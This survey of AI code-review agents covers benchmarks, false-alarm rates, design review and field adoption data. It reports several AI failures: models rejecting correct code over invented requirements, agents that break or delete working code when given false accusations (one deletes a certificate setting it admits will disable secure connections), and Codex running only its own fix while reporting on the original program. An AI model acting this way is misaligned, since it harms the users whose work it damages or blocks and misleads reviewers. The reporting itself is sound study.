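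People and agents tended to catch different bugs. Compared with agents, human reviewers had 2.7 times the odds of catching maintainability problems, but less than half the odds of catching severe bugs and about 0.6 times the odds of catching reliability bugs. The way CRBugBench collected its bugs could exaggerate these differences, though it does not affect the agents' own results. Maintainability problems that reviewers miss rarely lead to bug reports, so they seldom appear among the human misses, whereas missed severe bugs probably do lead to reports.

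A newer model sometimes misses bugs that its predecessor caught. In some pairs of models, switching to the newer one lost up to 8.9% of detections even though the total rose. Switching to Opus 5 lost at most 1.2%.

### Why CR-Bench-v2 finds only a third

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues report much lower scores in *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026). They took bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real Python issues that Qiu and Gill also used, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. That left 174 tasks from 11 repositories. The March version, *CR-Bench* (2026), tested only two models. The new one tests four, each in a single pass and with a loop in which the model looks for bugs its first review missed. It also tests Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist.

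| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a self-review loop | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with a self-review loop | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B with a self-review loop | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

All the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 had escaped the original review, so its results are best compared with Opus 5's 64.2% on CRBugBench bugs found after the merge, not with its overall 71.9%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference in models, since GPT-5-mini found almost the same share of escaped bugs in both benchmarks (33.7% in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% in CRBugBench). On the escaped bugs in CRBugBench, Opus 5 scored about 31 points higher than GPT-5-mini. Including the bugs that people had caught raises Opus 5's score by nearly 8 more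 points.

Access to tools probably matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. The four models in CR-Bench-v2 saw only the title, description and diff, while the agents in CRBugBench could search the repository and run code. GPT-5-mini scored no better with those tools than with the self-review loop, though a stronger model may use them better. The two benchmarks also contain different bugs, so the similarity of GPT-5-mini's scores could be partly coincidence.

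CR-Bench-v2 tested older or smaller models without tools, so its results do not contradict the high scores for Opus 5. It concludes that agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge, but it cannot settle that question for the best systems because it did not test a leading 2026 agent.

Raters considered 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The usefulness rate covers only the comments a tool makes, so a tool that makes one sensible remark about error messages and misses a crash can score 100%. A team that judges a tool by whether its comments seem helpful could easily overlook how many bugs it misses.

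The usefulness scores are also uncertain. Three models rated the comments, with instructions to reject one only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. For GPT-5-mini with the self-review loop, one model rated 97.5% of the comments useful and another only 41.7%. The three models' detection scores for the same reviews were much closer, ranging from 28.2% to 37.4%. Pereira and colleagues also had three experienced developers classify 60 comments, and each pair of developers agreed on between 48% and 75% of them.

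### Security flaws and newer models

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on security flaws, using 265 changes to nine widely used projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers had merged every change before anyone reported the flaw. For most changes, the team confirmed the source of the flaw by running an attack that failed on the code before the change, worked after it and failed again after the fix. This is stronger evidence than tracing lines through the project's history.

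| Model | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences among the top four are not significant. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and failed to find only four that the older model had found. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the reviews, including its own, but when it replaced an earlier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the verdict changed on only seven of Opus 5.5's reviews, four in its favour and three against.

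These scores are not directly comparable with CRBugBench's, because a security review is narrower than a general search for bugs. Still, they suggest that the best agents of autumn 2026 can find about three-quarters of the security flaws that everyone involved in the original change missed. Models did not score clearly better on flaws fixed before their training data ended, so there is no firm sign that memorised fixes inflated the results.

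The failures resemble those in CRBugBench. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. One nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program had already released. All eight agents commented on the file, but four described the problem as memory that the program never releases, which is nearly the opposite, and the GPT models called it a logic error. A benchmark that gave credit for naming the right file would have counted all of these as successes.

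Average recall also fell as flaws spread across more files, from about 70% when the cause lay in one file to under 40% when it involved five or more. Diff size made little difference, unlike in CRBugBench. This suggests that the number of places a reviewer has to connect can matter more than the number of lines.

Using several models helps only up to a point. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, though the expected number would have been close to zero if their misses had been independent. Yihan Yang and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on these flaws in a security-review harness from Anthropic. It finished reviewing 22 of them and found six. In each of those six reviews, the correct finding was among more than a dozen that a developer would have had to check.

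## Tests on correct code: false alarms and harmful fixes

A high detection rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer that rejected every change would catch every known bug. Some models come close to doing this. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found that GPT-4.1, an older model, missed fewer than 2% of buggy hardware modules but rejected 59% of the correct ones. In tests from November 2026, six current models falsely rejected about 4% to 6% of short programs. If bugs are rare, even that rate makes most rejections wrong.

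### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a program labelled correct and a buggy version. The models could not run the code. In one prompt, the researchers asked only whether the program met the requirement. In a second they also asked for an explanation, and in a third they asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

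The longer prompts mostly made the models stricter. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell only from 2.4% to zero.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed the logic was faulty, often without an example to prove it. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that was not in the task. In 13%, it claimed a boundary error (such as "greater than" where the code needed "at least"), and in 12% it misread the requirement. The models seldom rejected correct code over style.

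### A replication finds errors in the answer key

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, mostly small and cheap ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. An audit of the original material turned up several problems:

- The MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them. Any program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones.
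- The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.
- More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors that the prompt told reviewers to ignore.
- Some programs labelled correct were wrong. Even after Farrag removed those that failed stronger tests, 79 of the remaining ones turned out to fail on valid inputs.

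The labels make a large difference to the results:

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| the same six, after the audit with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| the same six, after checks against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

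Newer models probably explain much of the drop between the first two rows, although Farrag also changed some settings. Much of the drop between the last two rows, which include the Java programs, comes from rejections that had looked like false alarms but were correct.

The final figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The two rates also rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if one counts as correct the programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer Java can store.

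The long prompt caused more false alarms but caught few additional bugs. The models accepted 0.8% of buggy programs with the long prompt and 1.0% with the short one. But the long prompt also produced explanations and fixes that developers could use. When the models correctly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. A team whose developers read the findings may therefore accept a few more false alarms, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict gains little from the long prompt.

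### Why rare bugs make most alarms false

As the scoring example in the first section showed, rejections become less reliable as bugs become rarer. If q is the share of submitted programs that are buggy, d the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and f the false-rejection rate, then

share of rejections that are false = (1 − q)f ÷ [(1 − q)f + qd]

With the explain-and-fix prompt, f is 5.9% and d is 99.2%.

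| Buggy programs in 100 | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Share of rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |

When fewer than about 5.6% of programs are buggy, most rejections are false. Catching more buggy programs cannot change this, because the reviewer already catches nearly all of them. Halving the false-rejection rate would help, but if one program in 100 were buggy, about three-quarters of rejections would still be false.

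### Hardware code

Mahmud tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. For each review, the model was given the specification and one module of 6 to 134 lines, which it could not simulate.

| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
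| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so a test of detection alone would have given them almost equal scores. When models rejected correct code, it was often because they had misapplied language rules or invented requirements, for example about timing.

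Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct hardware modules, but 16.3% of the programs that passed Farrag's first audit. Both prompts asked for a verdict followed by a short explanation, but the tasks were different, and some of the programs that passed the audit had hidden defects. A team therefore cannot assume that a model's false-rejection rate on one benchmark applies to its own code.

### When a false alarm leads to an edit

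A false alarm does more damage when an agent acts on it. In the experiment where Claude and Codex reviewed each other, Codex broke 13 of Claude's correct programs. Farrag ran 121 fixes that models had proposed for programs still considered correct after all the checks, and 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run.

Whether automatic fixing does more good than harm depends on how many programs are buggy to begin with. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, applying every fix would repair about nine and break one or two. If only one in 100 is buggy, it would repair about 0.9 and break about 1.7. The 1.7 figure is rough, because the true share of harmful fixes could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. At 14%, applying every fix would break about as many programs as it repaired.

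A writing agent can also damage correct work by acting on a false finding. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in six areas, including coding. Each agent began with correct work or produced it, then received a message, document or note containing a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The agent had no way to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

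In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its work in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 60.1%, the highest. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that deleting a certificate setting would disable a site's secure connections, and then deleted it. These rates combine all six areas and may overstate the danger in code review, where a writer can often check a finding by reading or running the code.

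A model that can recognise bad advice may still follow it. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models buggy Python programs with a plausible but wrong diagnosis. When asked only to judge the diagnosis, the models usually rejected it. When asked to repair the program, they tended to follow it anyway, and the three open models produced fewer working programs than they did with no diagnosis. The programs were already broken, so the experiment does not measure damage to working code, but it suggests having the writer judge each finding in a separate step before editing.

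Mao and colleagues tested a rule that required an agent to cite new evidence that can be checked in the files before reversing or deleting verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the rule cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Software that blocked such actions whenever the agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation cut it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the results cannot show how often these safeguards would make an agent ignore a real bug.

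### Reasoning first and running the code

Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. Mahmud tested the opposite order on three weaker models. Moving the explanation ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and also telling the model to trace the code step by step raised it by 13. The tracing instruction did not help if the verdict still came first.

With both changes, GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The changes had little effect on models that already reasoned at length before answering. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 90% of modules.

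Whether running the code helps depends on what the reviewer runs. Farrag showed the six models how each program performed on the examples in its requirement. This lowered false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels and had no clear effect on the final labels.

Farrag also let OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, run code while reviewing HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%), some of which may have had real defects. Codex used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of them, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which cannot show that the original was faulty. It ran a program as submitted only once. Permission to run code evidently does not ensure that a reviewer tests the submitted version, so the instructions should require it.

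### Tests as a filter

Jin and Chen used the proposed fix to check the rejection. Their filter runs the original program and the fix on the available tests and on extra inputs generated by a model:

1. If both pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection.
2. If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns the rejection.
3. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
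4. If both fail, the model reviews the program again, for up to two rounds.

In the original study, the filter cut average false rejection on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, with the MBPP tests actually running, it overturned 62 of 195 apparently false rejections of Python programs. The apparent false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Many of the rejections it left standing were justified. Of the 58 rejections that later checks did not show to be justified, it overturned 30. Examples from the written requirement worked about as well as hidden tests, so a team may not need a hidden test suite, but it does need examples that cover the new behaviour, and a project's existing tests may not cover it.

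Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested older or smaller models as reviewers of patches that a GPT-5.4 agent had written for real repositories. Given an organised summary with unchecked warnings, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the faulty patches and 62% of the acceptable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Given the official test results, it judged every patch correctly, but those same tests had determined which patches counted as acceptable, so it had more or less been given the answers.

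Without the official tests, a system that combined automatic checks, generated tests and a small reviewer caught 76% of the faulty patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were faulty, and of those that passed, only 30% were acceptable. About 70% of the non-empty patches in the set were faulty, so failing a test was modest evidence of a fault, and passing was hardly any evidence that the patch worked.

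### Requiring a failing input

Jin and Chen suggest that a reviewer should quote the requirement it thinks the code violates and give an input that proves it. In the free-shipping example, a script can check the claim that "an order of exactly 50 euros costs 4.90 to ship instead of nothing". A reviewer that says the total "might be text" would have to find an order for which that happens, and no such order exists.

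In Farrag's study, a supposedly correct program and the reviewer's fix gave different outputs for a valid input in 64 cases. According to the requirement, the fix was right in 57 of these cases and the original program in two. Neither Farrag nor Jin and Chen measured how far a rule requiring a failing input would reduce false rejections. Running the input shows only what the program does, so someone must still decide what it should do. The rule suits wrong outputs better than problems such as confusing names or duplicated code, which a team could let the reviewer raise in comments that do not block the merge.

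A second model can also check findings one at a time. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, using 433 warnings from a conventional bug-finding tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of them false. The best method combined a language model with an analysis of the paths a program could take. It removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones. The warnings covered only three narrow types of bug, such as division by zero. False findings written by another language model may be vaguer and more persuasive than these warnings, and so harder to dismiss.

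### From short programs to real pull requests

The models in Farrag's study caught about 99% of the short buggy programs, whereas Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the confirmed bugs in real code changes. These programs are easier to review because each has a written requirement and fits on a page, so the reviewer has nearly everything it needs. The coupon bug would not show up in such a test, because it lies outside the shipping function. The benchmarks are also public, so models may have seen the programs in training.

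Planted bugs are also easier to find. Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones.

False alarms could also be more common in larger changes. If a reviewer had an independent 5.9% chance of rejecting each of ten correct functions in a pull request, it would reject at least one 46% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and a reviewer can use the surrounding code to rule out some suspicions.

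Measuring the true rate would require a set of pull requests known to be correct, which is hard to assemble. A pull request may contain a bug that nobody has reported, and Farrag found dozens of such bugs even in short benchmark programs. Someone would have to investigate every disputed finding, in code that is much longer than those programs and has no complete written requirement.

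## Reviews of designs and plans

Agents can also review a design before anyone writes the code. In tests from November 2026, a single agent found almost nine in ten of the planted faults that were visible in a design document. Agents have done much worse at judging whether a requirement is necessary or correct. No published experiment appears to compare current agents with experienced designers on the same documents.

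### What a design reviewer looks for

A design reviewer starts with the requirement. For the free-shipping rule, someone has to decide whether the 50-euro threshold applies to the total before or after coupons. The reviewer then looks at the architecture and interfaces, such as which part of the shop calculates the discounted total and what it passes to the shipping function. The reviewer may also ask whether a fix belongs in the checkout page or in the shipping function, and whether the change touches more of the shop than it needs to.

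*Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that has a coding agent write its plan for a developer to review. The agent shows what the developer needs to judge the plan's scope, premises, decisions and commitments, and collapses the rest. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 checks that the Japanese company Fujitsu applies to design documents. Junior engineers can do some of them, such as looking for ambiguous wording. Six, including checking that the design is feasible, need an expert for at least part of the work.

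Critiques of a design are harder to score than bug reports because there is often no test to run, and several designs may be acceptable. For example, an online shop's checkout page could subtract coupons before it calls the shipping function, or the function could take the coupons as a second input. Both would charge the right fee, and the better choice depends on what the shop plans to build next. A benchmark that accepted only one answer would penalise a reviewer for recommending the other. According to *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), most benchmarks for fixing software issues have no reference plans.

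### Where a fix belongs and how far it should reach

One way to avoid the problem is to judge a plan by the resulting code. Qiu and Gill describe two such cases from their tests of Adversarial Review on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first case, matplotlib-20826, is a bug in a plotting library. When a user cleared one of several linked plots, the program erased the settings for which axis labels the user had hidden. The agent without review and the MARS panel both left that behavior in place and added code to restore the settings afterward. Their patches were 45 and 50 lines long, and both failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the agent changed the deeper function that was erasing the settings. This patch was about 20 lines long and was the only one that passed.

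Review made the result worse in astropy-14182. The issue asked for a new option, `header_rows`, in the part of an astronomy library that writes tables as formatted text. The agent without review added it in 24 lines and passed. During planning in Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic did not reject the question as out of scope, so the agent removed an existing setting and added a new `read()` method, and its 32-line patch failed.

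Qiu and Gill blame the failure on scope creep and suggest adding a critic that checks whether each finding falls within the request. But Astropy's maintainers also removed that setting and added a `read()` method in their own fix, so the reviewer's question was reasonable, and the patch may have failed because of how the agent wrote the extra code. Even with hidden tests, it can be hard to tell a bad design decision from a good one that the agent implemented badly.

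Two selected cases are not enough to estimate how often a review improves a design. The protocol included reviews of both the plan and the code, so the overall gain on SWE-bench Verified does not isolate the effect of the plan review.

### Design documents with planted faults

Experimenters can also plant faults in design documents, as they do in code. The largest such test is of Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, a workflow in which an "elephant" agent develops a design with a person over a long conversation. "Goldfish" agents that have not seen the conversation then review the resulting document, and one of them explains what it means. If the explanation is wrong, the document is probably unclear.

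A clear document can still specify the wrong thing. If a developer asks for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds and the document says five minutes, a reader who has seen only the document has no reason to object.

Farrag (2026) measured this effect in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, using 47 public design documents. An agent planted nine faults in each document, and another agent session wrote a matching conversation. Three of the faults were decisions missing from the document, three contradicted something agreed only in the conversation, and three were visible in the document itself, such as two conflicting statements. A Claude Opus model then reviewed each document in fresh sessions, with and without the conversation.

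| Reviewer | Missing decisions found | Conflicts with the conversation found | Visible faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| one reviewer, with the document and the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| one reviewer, with the document only | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Google's five-stage review, with the document only | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% follows from the test's design, because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a model could spot from the document alone. In the other columns, giving the reviewer the conversation raised the share of missing decisions it noticed by 32 percentage points and made almost no difference to how many visible faults it noticed. A team can therefore start a fresh session for the review and still supply the record of what the developer agreed to, but of seven design tools with a review step, only two explicitly list the original requirements as an input.

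Real conversations are messier than these scripts, which stated each decision once and never reversed it. For 15 documents, Farrag lengthened the conversation to about 10,000 words, and the reviewer still found 92% of the missing decisions.

Google's five-stage workflow includes separate stages for comprehension, technical critique and readiness for coding. It took about 9 minutes per document, compared with 1.8 minutes for a single reviewer, but found no more faults. Three single reviews together found 54.4% of the planted faults, compared with 44.9% for the workflow, and used less machine time. But they left a developer with about 69 findings to read, including duplicates. The workflow might do better in practice, where it can consult the code.

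These detection rates probably overstate how well the agents would do on real faults. Farrag also tested 11 documents that each contained a fault developers had later corrected, and reviewers found only three to five of these faults, depending on the reviewer. For the rates above, models both planted the faults and judged whether the reviews had found them.

Older models had trouble with long documents and tables. In Fukuda and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o (2024) found 96% of planted inconsistencies between pairs of documents with fewer than 500 Japanese characters, but only 33% when the documents had 6,000 to 7,000. On the short documents, it found 53% before the researchers converted the tables into a format that clearly marked the headings.

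### Judging requirements against experts

Judging whether a document's requirements are sound takes more outside knowledge than checking whether the document contradicts itself. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with a panel of three evaluators, two of whom had decades of experience. The panel assessed 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station and agreed on about 30 problems. Each model then assessed the same requirements 100 times, with a description of the project.

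Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) typically found 33% of the problems, and the experts had agreed on about half of the problems it reported. GPT-5 (2025) found 47% but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes the 47% to the best Anthropic model.

Opus 4.7 caught about half of the ambiguous requirements. It caught none of the unnecessary ones and missed about nine in ten of those that misstated the need behind them. A well-written program would reproduce both of these last two kinds of fault. The test was small and used one basic prompt. It also concerned a physical device, so the rates may differ for software. Because the experts wrote the answer key together, the study cannot show how many problems one expert working alone would have found.

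Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) compared a model with people more directly, but they used an old model, GPT-4-Turbo. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?*, they repeated an experiment on requirements documents with the model in place of computer science students. The model reported few defects, and these rarely matched those in the sample solution.

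Giving people an AI assistant has not clearly helped either. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for problems such as vague pronouns and contradictions in the requirements documents for two video games. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, May 2025) and the other without it. Their F1 scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, though the margins of error overlapped, and they saved no time. Students who used ChatGPT first improved by about 7% between the two sessions, compared with 12% for those who used it second. The researchers suspect that relying on the tool slowed the first group's learning.

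### How well people review designs

Human reviewers are at best moderately good at finding faults in designs and plans. The average detection rate of 57% cited earlier covers inspections of both code and design documents. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta studied only requirements documents, which 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers inspected in teams of three. The faults were already in the documents or arose accidentally while the researchers adapted them.

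Human teams found more faults when each member followed a procedure for one class of fault. A general checklist was no better than reading without one. Meetings brought no net gain because the teams lost about as many findings as they added. The five-stage review in Farrag's experiment also divided the work, in this case among agents, but it found no more than one reviewer did.

These human results cannot be compared directly with the agents' scores, because the documents and faults were different. Neither Farrag's 88% for visible faults nor the 33% in Shefa and colleagues' test shows whether agents do better or worse than the 57% for people. For now, the evidence supports using an agent as an extra check on consistency and on decisions already made, but not as a replacement for the people who decide what to build. Agents are also less likely than people to catch maintainability problems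 in code, which is a reason for caution about using them to review architecture, where maintainability is often the main concern.

In architecture review, checking whether code follows a recorded decision may be easier to automate than judging whether the decision was wise, because only the check has a written standard to work from. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) studies whether models can detect when open-source code breaks such a decision.

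### Does work on a plan improve the code?

No published experiment seems to have compared the code that agents write with and without a review of the plan. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) says nobody knows whether the plan files that agents leave in open-source projects affect outcomes. It calls this the most pressing open question and proposes comparing changes made with and without plans by how quickly teams merge them and how often they are undone.

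The closest evidence concerns writing a plan rather than reviewing one. Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, paired two small open models on 164 short Python problems. The coding model alone solved 128. The pair solved 124 when the other model planned the solution first, and 144 when it reviewed the finished code instead. The loss of four problems could easily be chance, and many of the failures were trivial. In seven of the 15 programs that planning broke, the coding model used a library the plan had suggested without importing it. Each problem also asks for only a single function, which leaves little to design, so the result is weak evidence about plans for a large code base.

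Miller also found that code review added 9.8 percentage points when the problems came with detailed descriptions and examples, but only 2.3 on a second set that mostly had one-line descriptions. Having a model fill in the missing detail before the review did not help on the second set. The two sets contain different problems, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits Farrag's finding that a reviewer needs to know what the developer decided.

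### Are faults cheaper to fix before the code exists?

The usual argument for reviewing designs is that faults cost far more to fix later. Fagan put the difference at 10 to 100 times. Shefa and colleagues cite figures in which a requirements error costs about 8 times as much to correct during design, 100 times as much during integration and testing, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is operating.

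Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced such claims to a few sources, many from the 1970s, whose data are no longer available. The figures that Shefa and colleagues repeat draw partly on a 2004 report on NASA projects, which lists nine earlier estimates of how costs grow. Only one is based on real project data, and several others are invented examples.

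Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their working time. The table shows the median time, in minutes, to find, fix and check a fault.

| Origin of the fault | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

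Some faults took longer to fix in later tests, but the median time never more than tripled, and nearly all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The slowest fixes also took at most three times as long.

The data stop before delivery, so they leave out the cost of faults that reach customers. Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixing a fault after delivery costs more than 100 times as much on large projects, though they did not publish the underlying data. The projects in the data were also mostly small, with a median length of 61 days, and all followed a disciplined method with regular reviews, which may have kept late fixes cheap.

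A team therefore should not assume that an agent's design review will save 100 times its cost. Coding agents could reduce the benefit further by making code cheap to rewrite before release. The case for design review is stronger for decisions that are hard to reverse after release, such as the format of stored data or an interface that other companies' programs use.

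## Records and surveys of review agents in daily use

Developers act on 17% to 74% of review agents' comments, depending on the study. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, and none of these rates measures how often the agents were right. Records from hundreds of companies show that code review has slowed since developers began using coding agents, although most of those companies have AI review tools.

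### Suggestions in public projects

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects. Each conversation concerns a particular block of code. The data end in November 2025, before the current models came out.

GitHub lets a reviewer attach replacement code to a comment, and the author can apply that code directly. Authors adopted 56.5% of these suggestions when they came from people and 16.6% when they came from agents. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original, and stayed in the merged version. The last two rows of the table follow from these rates.

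| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| conversations started | 123,393 | 155,397 |
| suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| suggestions adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| suggestions not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

Agents made about as many suggestions that authors adopted as people did, but more than six times as many that authors did not adopt. The gap in adoption rates is as wide for defects as for style. Authors adopted 53.7% of people's suggestions for fixing defects and 16.7% of agents'.

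The comparison is probably somewhat biased in favour of people. Human reviewers attached code to 21% of their conversations and agents to 57%, so people may have done it mainly when they were sure of the answer. An author who needs a colleague's approval to merge also has a reason to accept their suggestion, whereas most agents' comments are optional.

A suggestion can be useful even if it isn't adopted. In a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a response, developers fixed the code in a different way for 24.0%, and another 28.7% were incorrect. Developers considered 16.4% unnecessary. For 11.2%, they said they had fixed the issue, but the researchers found no matching edit.

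When authors adopted them, agents' suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for people's suggestions. Cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a program, rose slightly after agents' suggestions and fell slightly after people's. These differences are small and do not necessarily mean that the code got worse. For example, adding a missing check for an invalid order adds both a line and a path.

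People also used reviews for more purposes than agents did. Over 95% of agents' comments proposed improvements or reported defects, while 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand the change. Agents rarely made suggestions that passed on knowledge about the project, such as the new name of a class. When people made such suggestions, code authors adopted 75.8% of them.

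When people reviewed code written by an agent, their conversations were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. In one 16-turn conversation, the coding agent offered to open a separate pull request, then wrote that it could not. Reviews that agents started were much shorter, and at least 85% ended without follow-up.

Few public records show agents reviewing each other's code. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations that began with an agent commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. A related edit followed the agent's first comments, with no further discussion, in 30.9% of the 928 conversations, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. The researchers could identify agents only by account name, so some of the code and comments they counted as human may have come from AI.

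### What developers tell CodeRabbit

Replies to an agent's comments give a better idea of why developers reject them. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit left in 239 public projects. They kept the 31,073 that received a reply and used GPT-5.1 to classify the replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

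| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| the problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| the developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| the developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| the comment was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| the developer had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned that a program might keep loading pages forever, but the server already prevented this. In another case, it recommended adding error handling, and the developer replied that the prototype did not need any. That comment was valid but unwanted, as were 42% of the rejected comments.

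Overall, developers dismissed as false alarms about a quarter of the comments they answered. The true rate could be quite different, because only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply. Developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying, while those who disagree may want to explain why. The classification was also biased towards rejection, because GPT-5.1 had to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer showed an intention to act or called in another person.

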